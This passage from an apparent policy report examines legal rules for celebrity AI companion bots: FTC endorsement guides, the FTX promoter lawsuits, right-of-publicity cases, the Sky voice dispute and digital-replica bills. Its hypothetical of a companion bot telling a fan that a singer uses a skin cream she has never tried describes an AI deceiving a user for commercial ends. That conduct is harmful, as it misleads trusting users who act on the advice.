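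Other users know at the start that they are talking to an AI but lose sight of it. *RealityTest* describes companions as a setting in which this awareness "may fade". Only 7 of its 356 reports of uncertainty came from companion or therapy bots, while 277 came from customer service. This may mean that such lapses are rare, but people who are completely absorbed would not report any uncertainty. Timed reminders suit these users if the timing is based on total use over several days rather than on each session. A reminder would be more useful when a user proposes a meeting, offers money or makes a decision based on what the "star" wants.

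Many users know exactly what the bot is and are attached to it anyway, like the fans who call the AI streamer Neuro-sama a friend. Reminders that it is a bot could arguably hurt the loneliest of them. Someone who talks to a bot because he has nobody else might feel ashamed when told every three hours that it isn't a person, or he might lose the comfort without gaining any company. This is plausible but has not been tested directly, and a reminder might equally prompt him to call a relative. The possible harm is a better reason to word reminders kindly, and to avoid interrupting someone in distress with one, than to abandon them, because a company cannot easily distinguish him from a user who has forgotten that the bot isn't a person.

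The more serious risks for him are the hours he spends, the advice he takes and the sudden loss of the bot. When the companion service Replika restricted its romantic features in February 2023, users reported grief, according to Mills. They already knew that Replika was software, so advance warning and a gradual change would have helped them more than an AI label.

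## Endorsement rules when a celebrity's bot recommends a product

An AI label can make it clear to a fan that they are talking to a bot, but the fan may still buy what the bot recommends. Suppose a singer, Ada Finch, licenses her voice and manner to a companion app. A fan called Owen mentions that his face is peeling after a week of working outdoors. The bot answers in Finch's voice, "I love Lumel. I put it on every night after a show." Lumel is a skin cream that Finch has never used, and only Owen hears the recommendation.

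In the United States, the closest rules are the *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains how it applies the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices. The Guides are not binding law, so to act against the makers of Owen's message, the FTC would have to conclude that the message broke the Act.

### Who is speaking

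The FTC defines an endorsement as any promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. It calls that person the endorser, even if they only appear to hold the opinion. Finch can therefore be the endorser of Lumel even though software wrote the sentence. In one of the agency's examples, a famous golfer endorses a brand of golf balls just by hitting them on camera. In another, an actor reading from a script says an exercise machine is the best he has tried, which is an endorsement because viewers will think he means it. It would not be one if he only explained how the machine works and what it costs.

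Much therefore depends on what fans believe. Some may think Finch sent the message herself. Others will know it came from software but assume she told the company what she likes, since she licensed the bot. Both groups would take the recommendation as hers, so an AI label does not settle whether it counts as her endorsement.

The FTC exempts obviously fictional scenes, such as two shoppers praising a detergent in a commercial, and the app company could argue that its companion is fiction too. That defence is weak for a bot sold under Finch's own name but stronger for a character like Billie, who was not presented as Kendall Jenner.

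The message also has to be promotional. If the maker of Lumel paid nobody, and the language model produced a brand name that suited the conversation, the remark is probably not an endorsement. The FTC takes this view of a dog owner who buys a new dog food and praises it online, because nobody can attribute the praise to the manufacturer. The remark would still mislead Owen as much as a paid endorsement would, and the FTC might treat it as a deceptive practice by the app company. The Guides have no example of software that invents a celebrity's favourite products unprompted.

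### Whether she uses the cream

An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion. If the advertisement says or implies that she uses the product, she must really have been using it when she gave the endorsement. The line about every night after a show fails this test. Cutting it and keeping "I love Lumel" would not help much, because praise can imply use. The FTC gives the example of a radio DJ who talks about enjoying coffee from a particular machine in the morning. If the DJ has used the machine only at the manufacturer's demonstration, the advertisement is deceptive.

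Suppose instead that Finch does use Lumel and has agreed to endorse it. The advertiser may paraphrase her but not distort her view, and it may keep using the endorsement only while it has good reason to believe she still holds that view. If the maker changes the formula, it has to ask her again.

These duties are manageable for a commercial with one script. A companion words its endorsement differently for each fan, and it may tell Owen that the cream healed Finch's own peeling skin in two days. The FTC describes an influencer who, unprompted by the advertiser, tells followers that a body lotion cures eczema. The influencer is liable for making the claim without a reasonable basis, and the advertiser is liable if it has no evidence for the claim. A company that pays for a bot's praise probably takes on a similar risk for whatever the bot improvises.

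The app could reduce that risk by using a sentence Finch has approved, instead of the model's wording, whenever a sponsored product comes up. It would also have to control how the bot uses her past statements. The FTC lets an old post stay online if its date is clear, but an advertiser who shares it again after changing the product must check that the endorser still agrees. A bot that repeats something Finch said in an interview three years ago is closer to sharing an old post again than to leaving one online, because Owen hears it as her current opinion.

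### Payment and how to disclose it

A connection between an endorser and a seller must be disclosed if it might affect how much weight people give the endorsement and "a significant minority of the audience" does not understand or expect it. A film star does not have to disclose her fee for a television commercial, because viewers know that stars are paid for those. A tennis player who praises an eye clinic on a talk show must disclose a contract with the clinic, because viewers may take the praise for ordinary conversation. A late-night chat with a celebrity's bot about peeling skin is much more like the talk show than the commercial.

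The Guides fit less well if Lumel's maker pays only the app company, because the maker may then have no connection with Finch. Her share of the app's revenue might count as one. If it doesn't, the FTC would have to rely on the general ban on deception. That would probably be enough, since Owen would still be mistaking an advertisement for a friend's advice.

Because the bot speaks, the disclosure has to be audible, and on a video call it should be on screen as well. It must also be unavoidable. An influencer who discloses a sponsor only on a profile page has not done enough, and the same presumably applies to a notice that appears at the start of a chat and has scrolled away by the time the bot mentions a product. It would be much better for the bot to say "Advertisement: the maker of Lumel paid for this recommendation" immediately before the recommendation.

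Even that would not make the message honest, because Finch has never used the cream. Adding "Ada Finch has not tried this product" would contradict the sentence that follows, and the FTC does not accept a disclosure that conflicts with the rest of the message. The company would have to remove the claim.

### An audience of one

The FTC wrote its examples for commercials, social media posts and reviews, but its definition of an endorsement sets no minimum audience. The closest example involves a company that targets a cholesterol advertisement at people who speak a particular foreign language and cannot understand English. The agency judges the disclosure from those people's point of view, so a disclosure in English is inadequate. For an advertisement aimed at older people, it takes account of viewers with diminished hearing, sight or cognitive abilities.

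A companion can target much more narrowly, since it may use what one person said five minutes ago. Thongbue Wongbandue had told Billie about his stroke and his confusion. If the bot had then sold him something, the FTC could reasonably have asked whether a man in his condition would have understood the notice. The FTC's examples do not mention this situation, but the same reasoning applies. This approach would also protect confused users better than California's reasonable-person test for AI labels.

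Other parts of the Guides are harder to apply to chatbots. The "significant minority" test cannot work for a single listener, so the agency would presumably have to consider everyone who received a similar recommendation. Anyone can record a television commercial and complain about it, but only Owen and the app company can see his chat, and the company may not keep a copy.

The FTC expects advertisers to instruct their endorsers, monitor them and correct problems. Good-faith efforts make enforcement less likely but don't rule it out. For a companion bot, the advertiser could do most of its monitoring with test accounts that pose as fans with dry skin, money worries or trouble sleeping.

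The Guides use different tests for each party:

| Party | When it may be liable | In Owen's case |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of Lumel, as advertiser | An endorsement is misleading or lacks evidence, or an unexpected connection goes undisclosed | Probably liable if it paid for the message, even if Finch is not |
| Ada Finch, as endorser | She makes a claim that she knows or should know is deceptive, or fails to disclose a connection | Uncertain, because the bot made the claim |
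| App company, as intermediary | It helps create or spread an endorsement that it knows or should know is deceptive | Probably liable if it set up the promotion without asking whether she used the cream |

If the bot urges Owen to upgrade his subscription, the app company is the advertiser itself and has an advertiser's duties.

Finch's liability depends heavily on what she knows. In one of the FTC's examples, a drug company shows a dermatologist a sound study but hides a better one that found no benefit. The company, not the dermatologist, is liable for the resulting claim. Finch could make a similar argument if the app added sponsored products without telling her. A celebrity who watches a roaster undercook five chickens and then tells viewers that it cooks perfectly in twenty minutes could not.

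This complicates the advice that licensors should ask to see test transcripts. If Finch reads one in which the bot claims to use Lumel, and she does nothing, she will find it harder to say she didn't know. Not reading the transcripts isn't safe either, because the test for liability includes what she should have known. Her simplest protection is a contract that bars the bot from recommending products in her name without her written approval.

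### The rule on fake testimonials

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since 21 October 2024, covers less than the Guides but has stronger penalties. Courts can impose civil penalties on businesses that knowingly break it. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), sent that December, reminded recipients of these penalties.

The rule prohibits businesses from creating or selling a celebrity testimonial that misrepresents whether the person exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. According to FTC staff guidance, it does not cover false opinions, such as someone saying they like a product when they do not. The bot's claim to use Lumel every night therefore matters more under the rule than its claim to love it, although "I love Lumel" could also imply that Finch has used the cream.

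FTC staff say the rule allows companies to use virtual influencers and AI avatars, but a business would break it by having a celebrity's avatar praise a product without the celebrity's permission, if reasonable consumers would think the celebrity had really given the testimonial. An unlicensed Taylor Swift bot that advertised a perfume could easily meet that description.

Finch's permission removes only that objection. Even if she agrees to the voice, the script and the fee, the testimonial will be false if she has never used the product. Owen could not sue under the rule in any case, because only the authorities can enforce it. The rule also does not generally require influencers to disclose sponsors, which the Guides still cover.

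The result would be the same under European law, with less argument about who the endorser is. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads consumers if it hides the commercial purpose of a message in a way that is likely to affect what they buy. The directive covers dealings with individual customers as well as published advertisements, and it gives extra weight to people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. Britain has similar rules, and since April 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. In both places, the main question would be whether Owen could tell that someone had paid for the recommendation.

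### Whether disclosure protects the listener

People often miss disclosures. In *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016), fewer than one in ten readers recognised a paid article designed to resemble news as advertising. When people do notice them, disclosures have some effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled earlier experiments and found that disclosure made people more likely to recognise and resist advertising, and lowered their opinion of the brand and the source.

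A notice can also be too weak to outweigh the message it accompanies. When the FTC tested testimonials with prominent warnings such as "Results not typical", people still took the results as typical. A brief notice about payment might likewise have little effect on Owen if he then hears the bot describe its bedtime routine in a voice he loves.

A fan's bond with the star could make a disclosure more or less effective. According to *Authenticity across human and synthetic influencers* (Lin, Fikry and colleagues, 2026), a review of 1,676 articles, followers prefer influencers who seem to act out of real interest, so a paid partnership can damage the relationship. Influencers respond by disclosing the deal and stressing that they truly like the product. A devoted fan may find that reassurance convincing, or may buy the product to support the star, so the disclosure informs him without making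 him more cautious. A fan who has confided in a companion for months might instead feel betrayed to learn that it was selling to him.

Lin and colleagues also report research suggesting that people follow a human influencer's recommendations more because they identify with the person, and a virtual influencer's more because the advice seems useful. A celebrity companion could persuade Owen for both reasons, since he admires Finch and the bot knows about his skin. Nobody seems to have tested that combination with and without a sponsorship notice. The test would be easy to add to an experiment on trust, and participants could choose between real creams at real prices.

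### Advertisements inside companion chats

Companion companies have good reason to try advertising. Fewer than 5% of users pay for a subscription, according to research by the advertising quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo cites. Per-minute pricing gives companies a reason to encourage attachment. A company that sells recommendations profits from users' trust, so it has a reason to make its bot more persuasive even if that doesn't make conversations longer.

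A small industry already places advertisements within chatbot conversations. The start-up Kontext raised $10 million for this in April 2025. PubMatic, which runs an automated advertising marketplace, gave its buyers access to Kontext's placements that December, and in June 2026 the advertising company Taboola opened its own system to outside chatbot developers. The market may still be modest, since the research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80% of US spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go on advertisements beside AI content rather than inside chats.

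The endorsement rules become important when the bot mentions a product in its own reply as something "I" use. An advertisement in a labelled box between two replies is much like any other online, and Owen could ignore it. Some of the audience may be children, since Deepsee.io found that 60% of 4,346 companion apps had store ratings that made them accessible to minors.

A company can also use what people tell a bot to choose the advertisements they see elsewhere. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using conversations with its AI this way that December, though it said it would not use topics such as health or religion. If Owen's chat about peeling skin led to a skin cream advertisement in another app, that would be a privacy issue, and the Endorsement Guides would not help him because no endorser would be involved.

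### Celebrities who promoted FTX

People who buy an endorsed product can lose far more than the few dollars a useless skin cream costs. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its customers lost billions, and investors sued the celebrities who had promoted it. The defendants included Tom Brady and Naomi Osaka, who in 2023 let Meta use their faces for its AI characters Bru and Tamika. The lawsuits show how a US court treats endorsers who say they knew nothing about a fraud.

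In May 2025, Judge K. Michael Moore in Florida dismissed 12 of the 14 claims (Baker McKenzie, *Tom Brady, Larry David, Gisele Bündchen and Other Celebrities Partially Let Off*, 2025). Five of these accused the celebrities of aiding fraud or the misuse of customers' money, which requires actual knowledge. The investors argued that the celebrities should have seen warning signs. Moore ruled that allegations that the defendants were careless, or even "look like idiots", were not enough to show knowledge. He also ruled that accepting money for promotion was not enough to make them part of a conspiracy.

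The consumer protection claims, which are the closest to Owen's situation, failed because the investors had not given the time, place and substance of the alleged deception. Bloomberg Law's *FTX-Linked Celebrities, Influencers Sidestep Most Claims* reports that the investors also had not shown that the celebrities knew of any deceptive practices. Moore left the investors free to try again with better evidence.

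The two surviving claims were under Florida and Oklahoma securities law, which can make people liable for helping to sell unregistered securities regardless of what they knew. In Florida, the investors still had to show that the celebrities had acted as partners or agents of FTX, a question Moore left for later. Adam Moskowitz, a lawyer for the investors, called the decision a victory because of this strict liability (Claims Journal, 2025).

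Skin cream is not a security, so if Owen sued Finch he would probably need to prove something about her knowledge, as the investors had to for most of their claims. A companion that recommends a new crypto token could put its licensor at greater risk, especially if she had a promotional contract with the token's issuer. Companies that copy finance influencers, as Peng and colleagues did in Taiwan, would need to be especially careful.

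Several FTX promoters have settled. Shaquille O'Neal agreed to pay $1.8 million, over $1 million more than his fee, according to Front Office Sports' *Udonis Haslem Settles Out of FTX Litigation*. Haslem, also a former basketball player, was paid in FTX shares once worth about $15 million on paper. The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* (2026) lists his settlement as $420,000, which was still awaiting the judge's preliminary approval in late May 2026. Brady and the basketball player Stephen Curry were among those still in the case in late 2025. Because O'Neal and Haslem settled, no court decided whether either was liable.

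These celebrities had at least agreed to promote FTX. In November 2026 the basketball player LeBron James sued an AI betting app over what Front Office Sports called a fake endorsement, twelve days after demanding that the company stop using his likeness.

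## The right of publicity: who controls a name, face, voice or style

LeBron James accuses the makers of a sports-betting app of using AI-generated images of him in their marketing without his permission (gen-ai.news, *LeBron James Sues Sports-Betting App for Using AI-Generated Images of Him*, 2026). In the United States, such a claim rests mainly on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It does not depend on whether any customer believed the images were real. A federal appeals court in New York named the right in 1953, in a dispute between two chewing gum companies over pictures of baseball players. Most states now recognise it in some form, but Congress has never passed a national version.

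### Elements and limits

California's version has been especially influential. Under the state's judge-made law, a celebrity must show that the defendant used her identity without her consent, gained an advantage from it and harmed her. Section 3344 of the Civil Code also makes anyone liable who knowingly uses a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. The person can recover their losses or $750, whichever is more, plus the profits from the use.

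The right of publicity allows people to report on famous people and make fun of them. Section 3344 exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns, so a newspaper can print James's photograph beside a story about his lawsuit. Parody also has strong protection. In 1996 a federal appeals court let Cardtoons sell trading cards that mocked baseball players' egos and salaries without the players' permission.

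Courts also protect work that turns a likeness into something substantially new. The California Supreme Court set out the test for this in 2001 in *Comedy III v. Saderup*. The artist Gary Saderup had sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. The court asked whether the likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or the "very sum and substance" of it. It accepted that Saderup was skilled but ruled against him because the drawing was a literal portrait whose value came mainly from the Stooges' fame.

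A California appeals court applied the test to digital figures in 2011. The band No Doubt had licensed its members' likenesses to the video game *Band Hero* for a few songs. Players found they could unlock the digital figure of the singer, Gwen Stefani, and have it perform other artists' songs without the rest of the band. The game company argued that the game as a whole was creative, but the court let the band's claim go ahead because the figures were exact copies doing what the band was famous for. So a company with a licence can still infringe the right if it goes beyond the agreed uses.

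### Imitated voices and a robot in a wig

In the mid-1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency had permission to use the song and never used Midler's name or picture. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988) a federal appeals court still held that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product is a tort under California law. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

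Tom Waits, who refused on principle to appear in commercials, won a similar case in 1992. To advertise a new flavour of corn chips, Frito-Lay's agency had hired a singer who specialised in imitating Waits's gravelly voice. The appeals court upheld damages of about $2.4 million, most of it punitive. It was satisfied that the jury had based its verdict on the copying of Waits's voice, not merely his musical style.

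In *White v. Samsung*, decided the same year, Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. The show's hostess, Vanna White, sued, although the advertisement had not copied her face or voice. The appeals court ruled that the robot was not her "likeness" under the California statute, but that judge-made law protected her identity more broadly. It held that a jury could find the advertisement had used her identity, because the details together pointed to only one person. A jury later awarded her $403,000.

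### Three unlicensed companions

These cases would apply differently to companions that copy different parts of a person. Suppose three companies base companions on an invented singer, Ada Finch, without asking her. The first uses her name and picture. The second, called Juno, has a different face but sounds like Finch. The third, called Wren, is a text chatbot with Finch's dry jokes, favourite words and habit of answering a question with a question.

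| | The Ada Finch bot | Juno | Wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Midler* and *Waits* | Not needed, because the statute already covers her name and picture | A strong claim if the voice is distinctive and widely known and the company imitated it on purpose | No claim, because Wren has no voice |
| *White* | A strong claim | Helps Finch if other details also point to her | A claim only if the details together clearly identify her |
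| *Comedy III* | The company's defence probably fails, because the bot is a literal portrait | The defence is weak if the voice is the main attraction | The defence is much stronger, because the company has created a new character |

*Midler* leaves unclear whether section 3344 covers a cloned voice like Juno's. The judges held that "voice" in the statute meant a person's actual voice, so an imitator's performance was not covered. A voice clone falls somewhere between the two, since software generates the sound after learning from the singer's own recordings. Finch could still use the judge-made rule, and the recordings used to build Juno would be good evidence that the company had copied her on purpose.

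Wren would be hard to challenge even if its hidden instructions read "talk like Ada Finch". Such an instruction would prove intent, but users would also have to recognise Finch, and many people tell dry jokes. Finch would have a stronger case if the company gave Wren her red boots and home town and advertised it as "a certain singer you already love". Those details would identify her much as the wig and game board identified White.

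### The Sky dispute

In September 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to be a voice of ChatGPT. She had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. She declined for personal reasons. That month OpenAI released five ChatGPT voices recorded by other people, including one called Sky.

Sky became famous on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a faster and more expressive version of ChatGPT. Many listeners thought the voice sounded like Johansson, and Altman posted one word, "her". Johansson said Altman had contacted her agent two days before the demonstration to ask her to reconsider, but the company went ahead before they could talk. She called the voice "eerily similar" to her own. Her lawyers wrote to OpenAI twice to ask how it had made Sky, and on 20 May the company said it was withdrawing the voice.

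OpenAI said that Sky's voice was that of another professional actress, speaking naturally. It said that casting directors had chosen five actors from more than 400 applicants, that the actors had recorded in the summer of 2023, and that Altman had then offered Johansson the chance to be a sixth voice. Altman said that OpenAI had never meant Sky to resemble her. *The Washington Post* reviewed documents and recordings that supported much of this. The actress's agent told the newspaper that OpenAI had mentioned neither Johansson nor the film to her client, and the actress said people who knew her well had never compared her voice to Johansson's.

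The American broadcaster NPR asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses. They found that Johansson's voice was more like Sky's than 98% of the others, but Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's were often closer still.

No court has ruled on the dispute. If one had, much would probably have depended on the order of events. Ford's agency asked Midler, was refused, and then hired an imitator and told her to copy Midler. OpenAI says it hired the actress before it approached Johansson and did not ask the actress to imitate anyone. If so, *Midler* would be a poor precedent for Johansson's case. A lawsuit would have let Johansson's lawyers check OpenAI's account against casting notes and messages.

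Altman's post would have been harder for OpenAI to explain. Even if the voice resembled Johansson's by accident, a company that advertises a voice by reminding people of a film star may be using her identity, as Samsung used White's. Johansson could have argued that the post did this, and OpenAI could have replied that it referred to a film about talking computers, though a single word is weak evidence for either reading.

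The hired actress had no power over the outcome of the dispute, and she lost a prominent job because her own voice resembled a more famous one. If the law gave Johansson control over every voice like hers, people who happen to sound like stars would find it harder to work. *Midler* protects them by requiring deliberate imitation for liability.

### Statutes on digital replicas

Legislators have since written laws specifically about AI copies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, defines a voice as a sound readily attributable to a particular person, whether real or simulated. That definition would cover Juno's voice, as long as listeners recognise Finch. The Act applies to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person has not authorised it. It also covers technology whose primary purpose is to produce such copies without permission.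 A website that offers unauthorised clones of singers could therefore be liable, but the developer of a general language model probably would not be. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist who records exclusively for it.

California and New York have also regulated the contracts by which people license their replicas. Their rules, in force since January 2025, are nearly identical. A clause in a contract for someone's services is unenforceable if three things are true:

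- It allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union with suitable terms on replicas represented the person.

All three conditions have to be met, so these laws offer little to film stars, whose lawyers negotiate for them. They are more useful to a young influencer who signs a standard form without a lawyer. Even she may have trouble using them, because a companion app could argue that its bot does not replace work she would have done. Caryn Marjorie, for example, could never have answered all her fans' messages herself.

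Denmark has proposed a right to one's own face and voice within copyright law. The European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) describes an earlier draft, which would make it illegal to publish a realistic digital imitation of someone's appearance or voice without consent. Protection would last for 50 years after death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). People could report imitations to online platforms through the EU's Digital Services Act, which already has procedures for removing illegal content. The unofficial English text in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025) extends this protection to foreigners, so it would cover Taylor Swift as well as ordinary Danes.

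That draft was meant to take effect in March 2026, then in July, but never did. The Danish government introduced a bill on 8 October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it will become law at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a photograph of Stampe into a video without her consent. Cyprus had already created a similar right by amending its copyright law in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

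### The NO FAKES Act

The main federal proposal in the United States is the NO FAKES Act, which would give every person, famous or not, a property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

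On 30 September Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) quotes the Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons calling it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The Senate could still hold an ordinary vote, but the bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

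The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. The replica must be part of a recording, image, video or transmission in which the person did not perform. This definition would cover Finch's cloned voice but not Wren's sentences. It would probably also exclude a text chatbot that used Finch's name and a real photograph of her, so California's older law would protect her better in that case.

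The person copied could sue, as could anyone who had acquired the right to authorise replicas by licence or inheritance. Parents could sue for their children, and record companies could sue for artists under exclusive contracts. A company that is not an online platform would be liable only if it knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that the replica was unauthorised. Even then, it would not be liable if it removed the replica as soon as it practically could.

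Under the Act, developers of general AI tools would be liable only if their product was primarily designed to copy specifically identified people without permission, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. OpenAI could therefore supply the language model for something like CarynAI without liability, even if the influencer had not agreed. A company that sold a ready-made voice clone of Finch would not have this protection.

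Platforms that host users' material would have to remove a replica after a valid notice, but would have no general duty to look for others. Large sites for user uploads would also have to block later copies that matched the "digital fingerprint" of the removed file. Matching works for a fake song that thousands of people upload again, but it does little about a companion, because each reply is a different file.

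Damages are also hard to calculate for companions. A company that was not an online service would owe $25,000 for each "work" containing an unauthorised replica, or the victim's losses plus its own profits if that was more. For a bot that has sent a thousand voice replies, the fixed sum would be $25 million if each reply counts as a work, but $25,000 if the whole bot counts as one. The bill has no rule for deciding which applies. It would also be unclear whether a reply to one user in a private chat makes the replica available "to the public".

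Sky is a useful test of the bill. Johansson would have to show that listeners could readily identify the voice as hers, which the NPR comparison makes uncertain, but not that Sky's actress meant to imitate her. The bill excuses a purely coincidental resemblance only if the person is not publicly recognised or their voice or likeness has no commercial value, and plainly neither is true of Johansson. But OpenAI would have been liable only if it knew about the replica, and because it withdrew Sky a week after the demonstration, it could probably have used the exception for prompt removal.

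The bill would also require living adults to sign their licences personally, limit each licence to ten years, and require it to describe the intended uses reasonably specifically. These requirements would not apply where a union agreement on replicas governs the licence. Unlike the state contract laws, they would apply even if the star had a lawyer.

The right would last ten years after death, and heirs could renew it five years at a time, up to a total of seventy years. Recordings or films still on sale would count as enough use for a renewal, so James Earl Jones's heirs could keep renewing the right within that limit as long as *Star Wars* is on sale.

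One licence provision could cause trouble for celebrities who change their minds. A replica in a recording, video or transmission could stay in use after the licence ended, on the terms the licence had set. That makes sense for a finished film, but a companion company might argue that it also lets its bot keep talking. Each new reply is a new replica, so the better reading is that permission to make more ends with the licence. It would be wise to state this in the contract.

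| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Who can enforce it | Toolmakers | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force | The person, their heirs or an exclusive record company | Liable if the tool's primary purpose is unauthorised copying | Liable if they know the copy is unauthorised |
| California and New York contract rules | In force | The person who signed the contract | No rules | No rules |
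| NO FAKES Act | A bill, blocked in the Senate on 30 September | The person, heirs, some licensees, parents or an exclusive record company | Liable if they design or market the tool for unauthorised copies of identified people | Must act on valid notices |
| Danish proposal | A bill, introduced on 8 October | The person imitated | The earlier draft concerns publication, not tools | Must handle reports under EU rules |

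Most existing state claims would survive the NO FAKES Act, because it would leave in place state laws on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025. Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under Revised NO FAKES Act* advises companies to start with the requirements the bill shares with current state laws, which they already have to meet.

### Meta's unauthorised celebrity bots

The state right of publicity is the most obvious basis for a legal claim over the chatbots modelled on Taylor Swift and other stars that Reuters found on Meta's platforms. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that California prohibits taking someone's name or likeness "for commercial advantage" unless the result is entirely new work. He did not think that exception applied, because the bots simply used the stars' images. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA agreed that prominent artists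 could sue Meta under state law.

Lemley's reading is stronger than Meta's possible defence that its software wrote a new conversation for every user. That defence is reasonable, since a romance between Swift and a user is new fiction. But the *Band Hero* players also created performances that never took place, and the court still looked at how literally the game depicted the band. The Swift bots used the singer's name and face, and users presumably came for her. Lemley's reading might not extend to a bot that turned a star into a very different character, such as a cyborg detective on Mars.

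The "parody" label would not help much, because a court would consider whether the bot actually made fun of Swift. The NO FAKES Act would expressly rule out a defence based on an AI label or a notice that the replica was unauthorised. Its parody exception would not apply to sexually explicit depictions. However, the Act would cover the bots' generated pictures but not their flirtatious messages.

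Meta's legal position is stronger for bots that users made. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields websites from liability for what their users publish, except in intellectual property claims. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes the right of publicity. The court that covers California decided in 2007 that the exception includes only federal rights, while the court that covers Pennsylvania allowed a newsreader's state claim against Facebook in 2021. The NO FAKES Act would count as an intellectual property law, so platforms could not use Section 230 against claims under it.

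Even without that change, Section 230 might not protect Meta for words and pictures that its own model generated. A court could reasonably find that the user had only named the character and Meta had supplied the rest. The Beijing court reasoned similarly about the bookkeeping app, though under Chinese law. American courts have not settled the point.

Vanniall, the performer whom Meta's assistant Muse imitated in a private text chat, would have a harder case than Swift. The chat involved no recording or generated picture for the newer statutes to cover, and no public listing. She could argue under state law that Meta had used her name in a product for its own benefit, but Meta would answer that the user chose her and that it did not "knowingly" use anyone.

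Other laws cover some of the pictures. According to the European Commission, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid notice. Reuters' testers received pictures of stars in lingerie and bathtubs, some of which may not be explicit enough to qualify.

### Satire and free speech

Alex Kozinski, a judge on the court that decided *White*, thought the decision went much too far. In a 1993 dissent he wrote that "overprotecting intellectual property is as harmful as underprotecting it". New work always builds on earlier work, he argued, and he worried that a right to stop anyone from reminding the public of a celebrity would take too much material away from other artists, advertisers and comedians.

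Cruz raised a related objection to the NO FAKES Act, asking whether the AI-generated images that President Trump regularly shares, or satire from *The Onion*, might break the law. The bill has exceptions for news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and for biographical works that do not give the false impression that the person took part. Blackburn maintained that the bill did not threaten free speech.

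The exceptions only partly answer the objection, because platforms would decide most cases long before a court did. A platform that leaves a video up after a notice risks paying damages, but it loses almost nothing by removing a lawful joke. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has criticised earlier versions of the bill on these grounds. The bill's penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice should discourage some abuse. But a comedian who wants a video back would have to sign a counter-notice before a notary, under penalty of perjury, and the platform could not restore the video for at least 14 days.

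The earlier Danish draft also exempted satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. That limit is meant for convincing fakes, but a politician could try to use it against a cruel and effective joke.

These objections are much stronger for short videos than for companions. A bot that flirts with fans in Swift's name is not commentary on her, and banning it would do very little harm to public debate. Some chatbots of real people deserve protection, such as a satirical version of a senator that answers every question by asking for money, or a museum's version of a late jazz singer that talks about her career. A law that protected a person's manner alone would also threaten novelists, impressionists and tribute acts. The newer statutes avoid this by requiring a recognisable voice or visual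 likeness, which is a good reason to accept that they do not cover Wren.

### No claim for the user

The right of publicity belongs to the person copied, so Owen, the invented fan who bought a skin cream because Finch's bot praised it, has no claim under it. If Finch never agreed to the bot, she can sue for the use of her identity and keep the damages, even if Owen was the one who lost money. If she signed a valid licence and the company stayed within it, neither of them has a claim under this right.

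The NO FAKES Act lists as plaintiffs only people or companies with an interest in the voice or likeness, and the parents of a child who has been copied. In the Beijing case, the bookkeeping app's owner had to pay Mr He but not the app's users, who had not sued. Thongbue Wongbandue's family would be no better placed under any of these laws, whether or not Kendall Jenner's licence was valid, because nobody had copied him.

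A celebrity's lawsuit can still help users indirectly by getting a bad bot taken down. A strict licence can help too, if the star bans sexual conversations or medical advice to protect her reputation. But she has little reason to object to a polite, flattering bot that users find very hard to stop talking to, and those users have no say under these laws. A harmed user would have to rely on other laws, such as those on negligence, defective products or deceptive practices, and would first have to work out which company to sue.

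## Who is responsible: licensor, deployer and model developer

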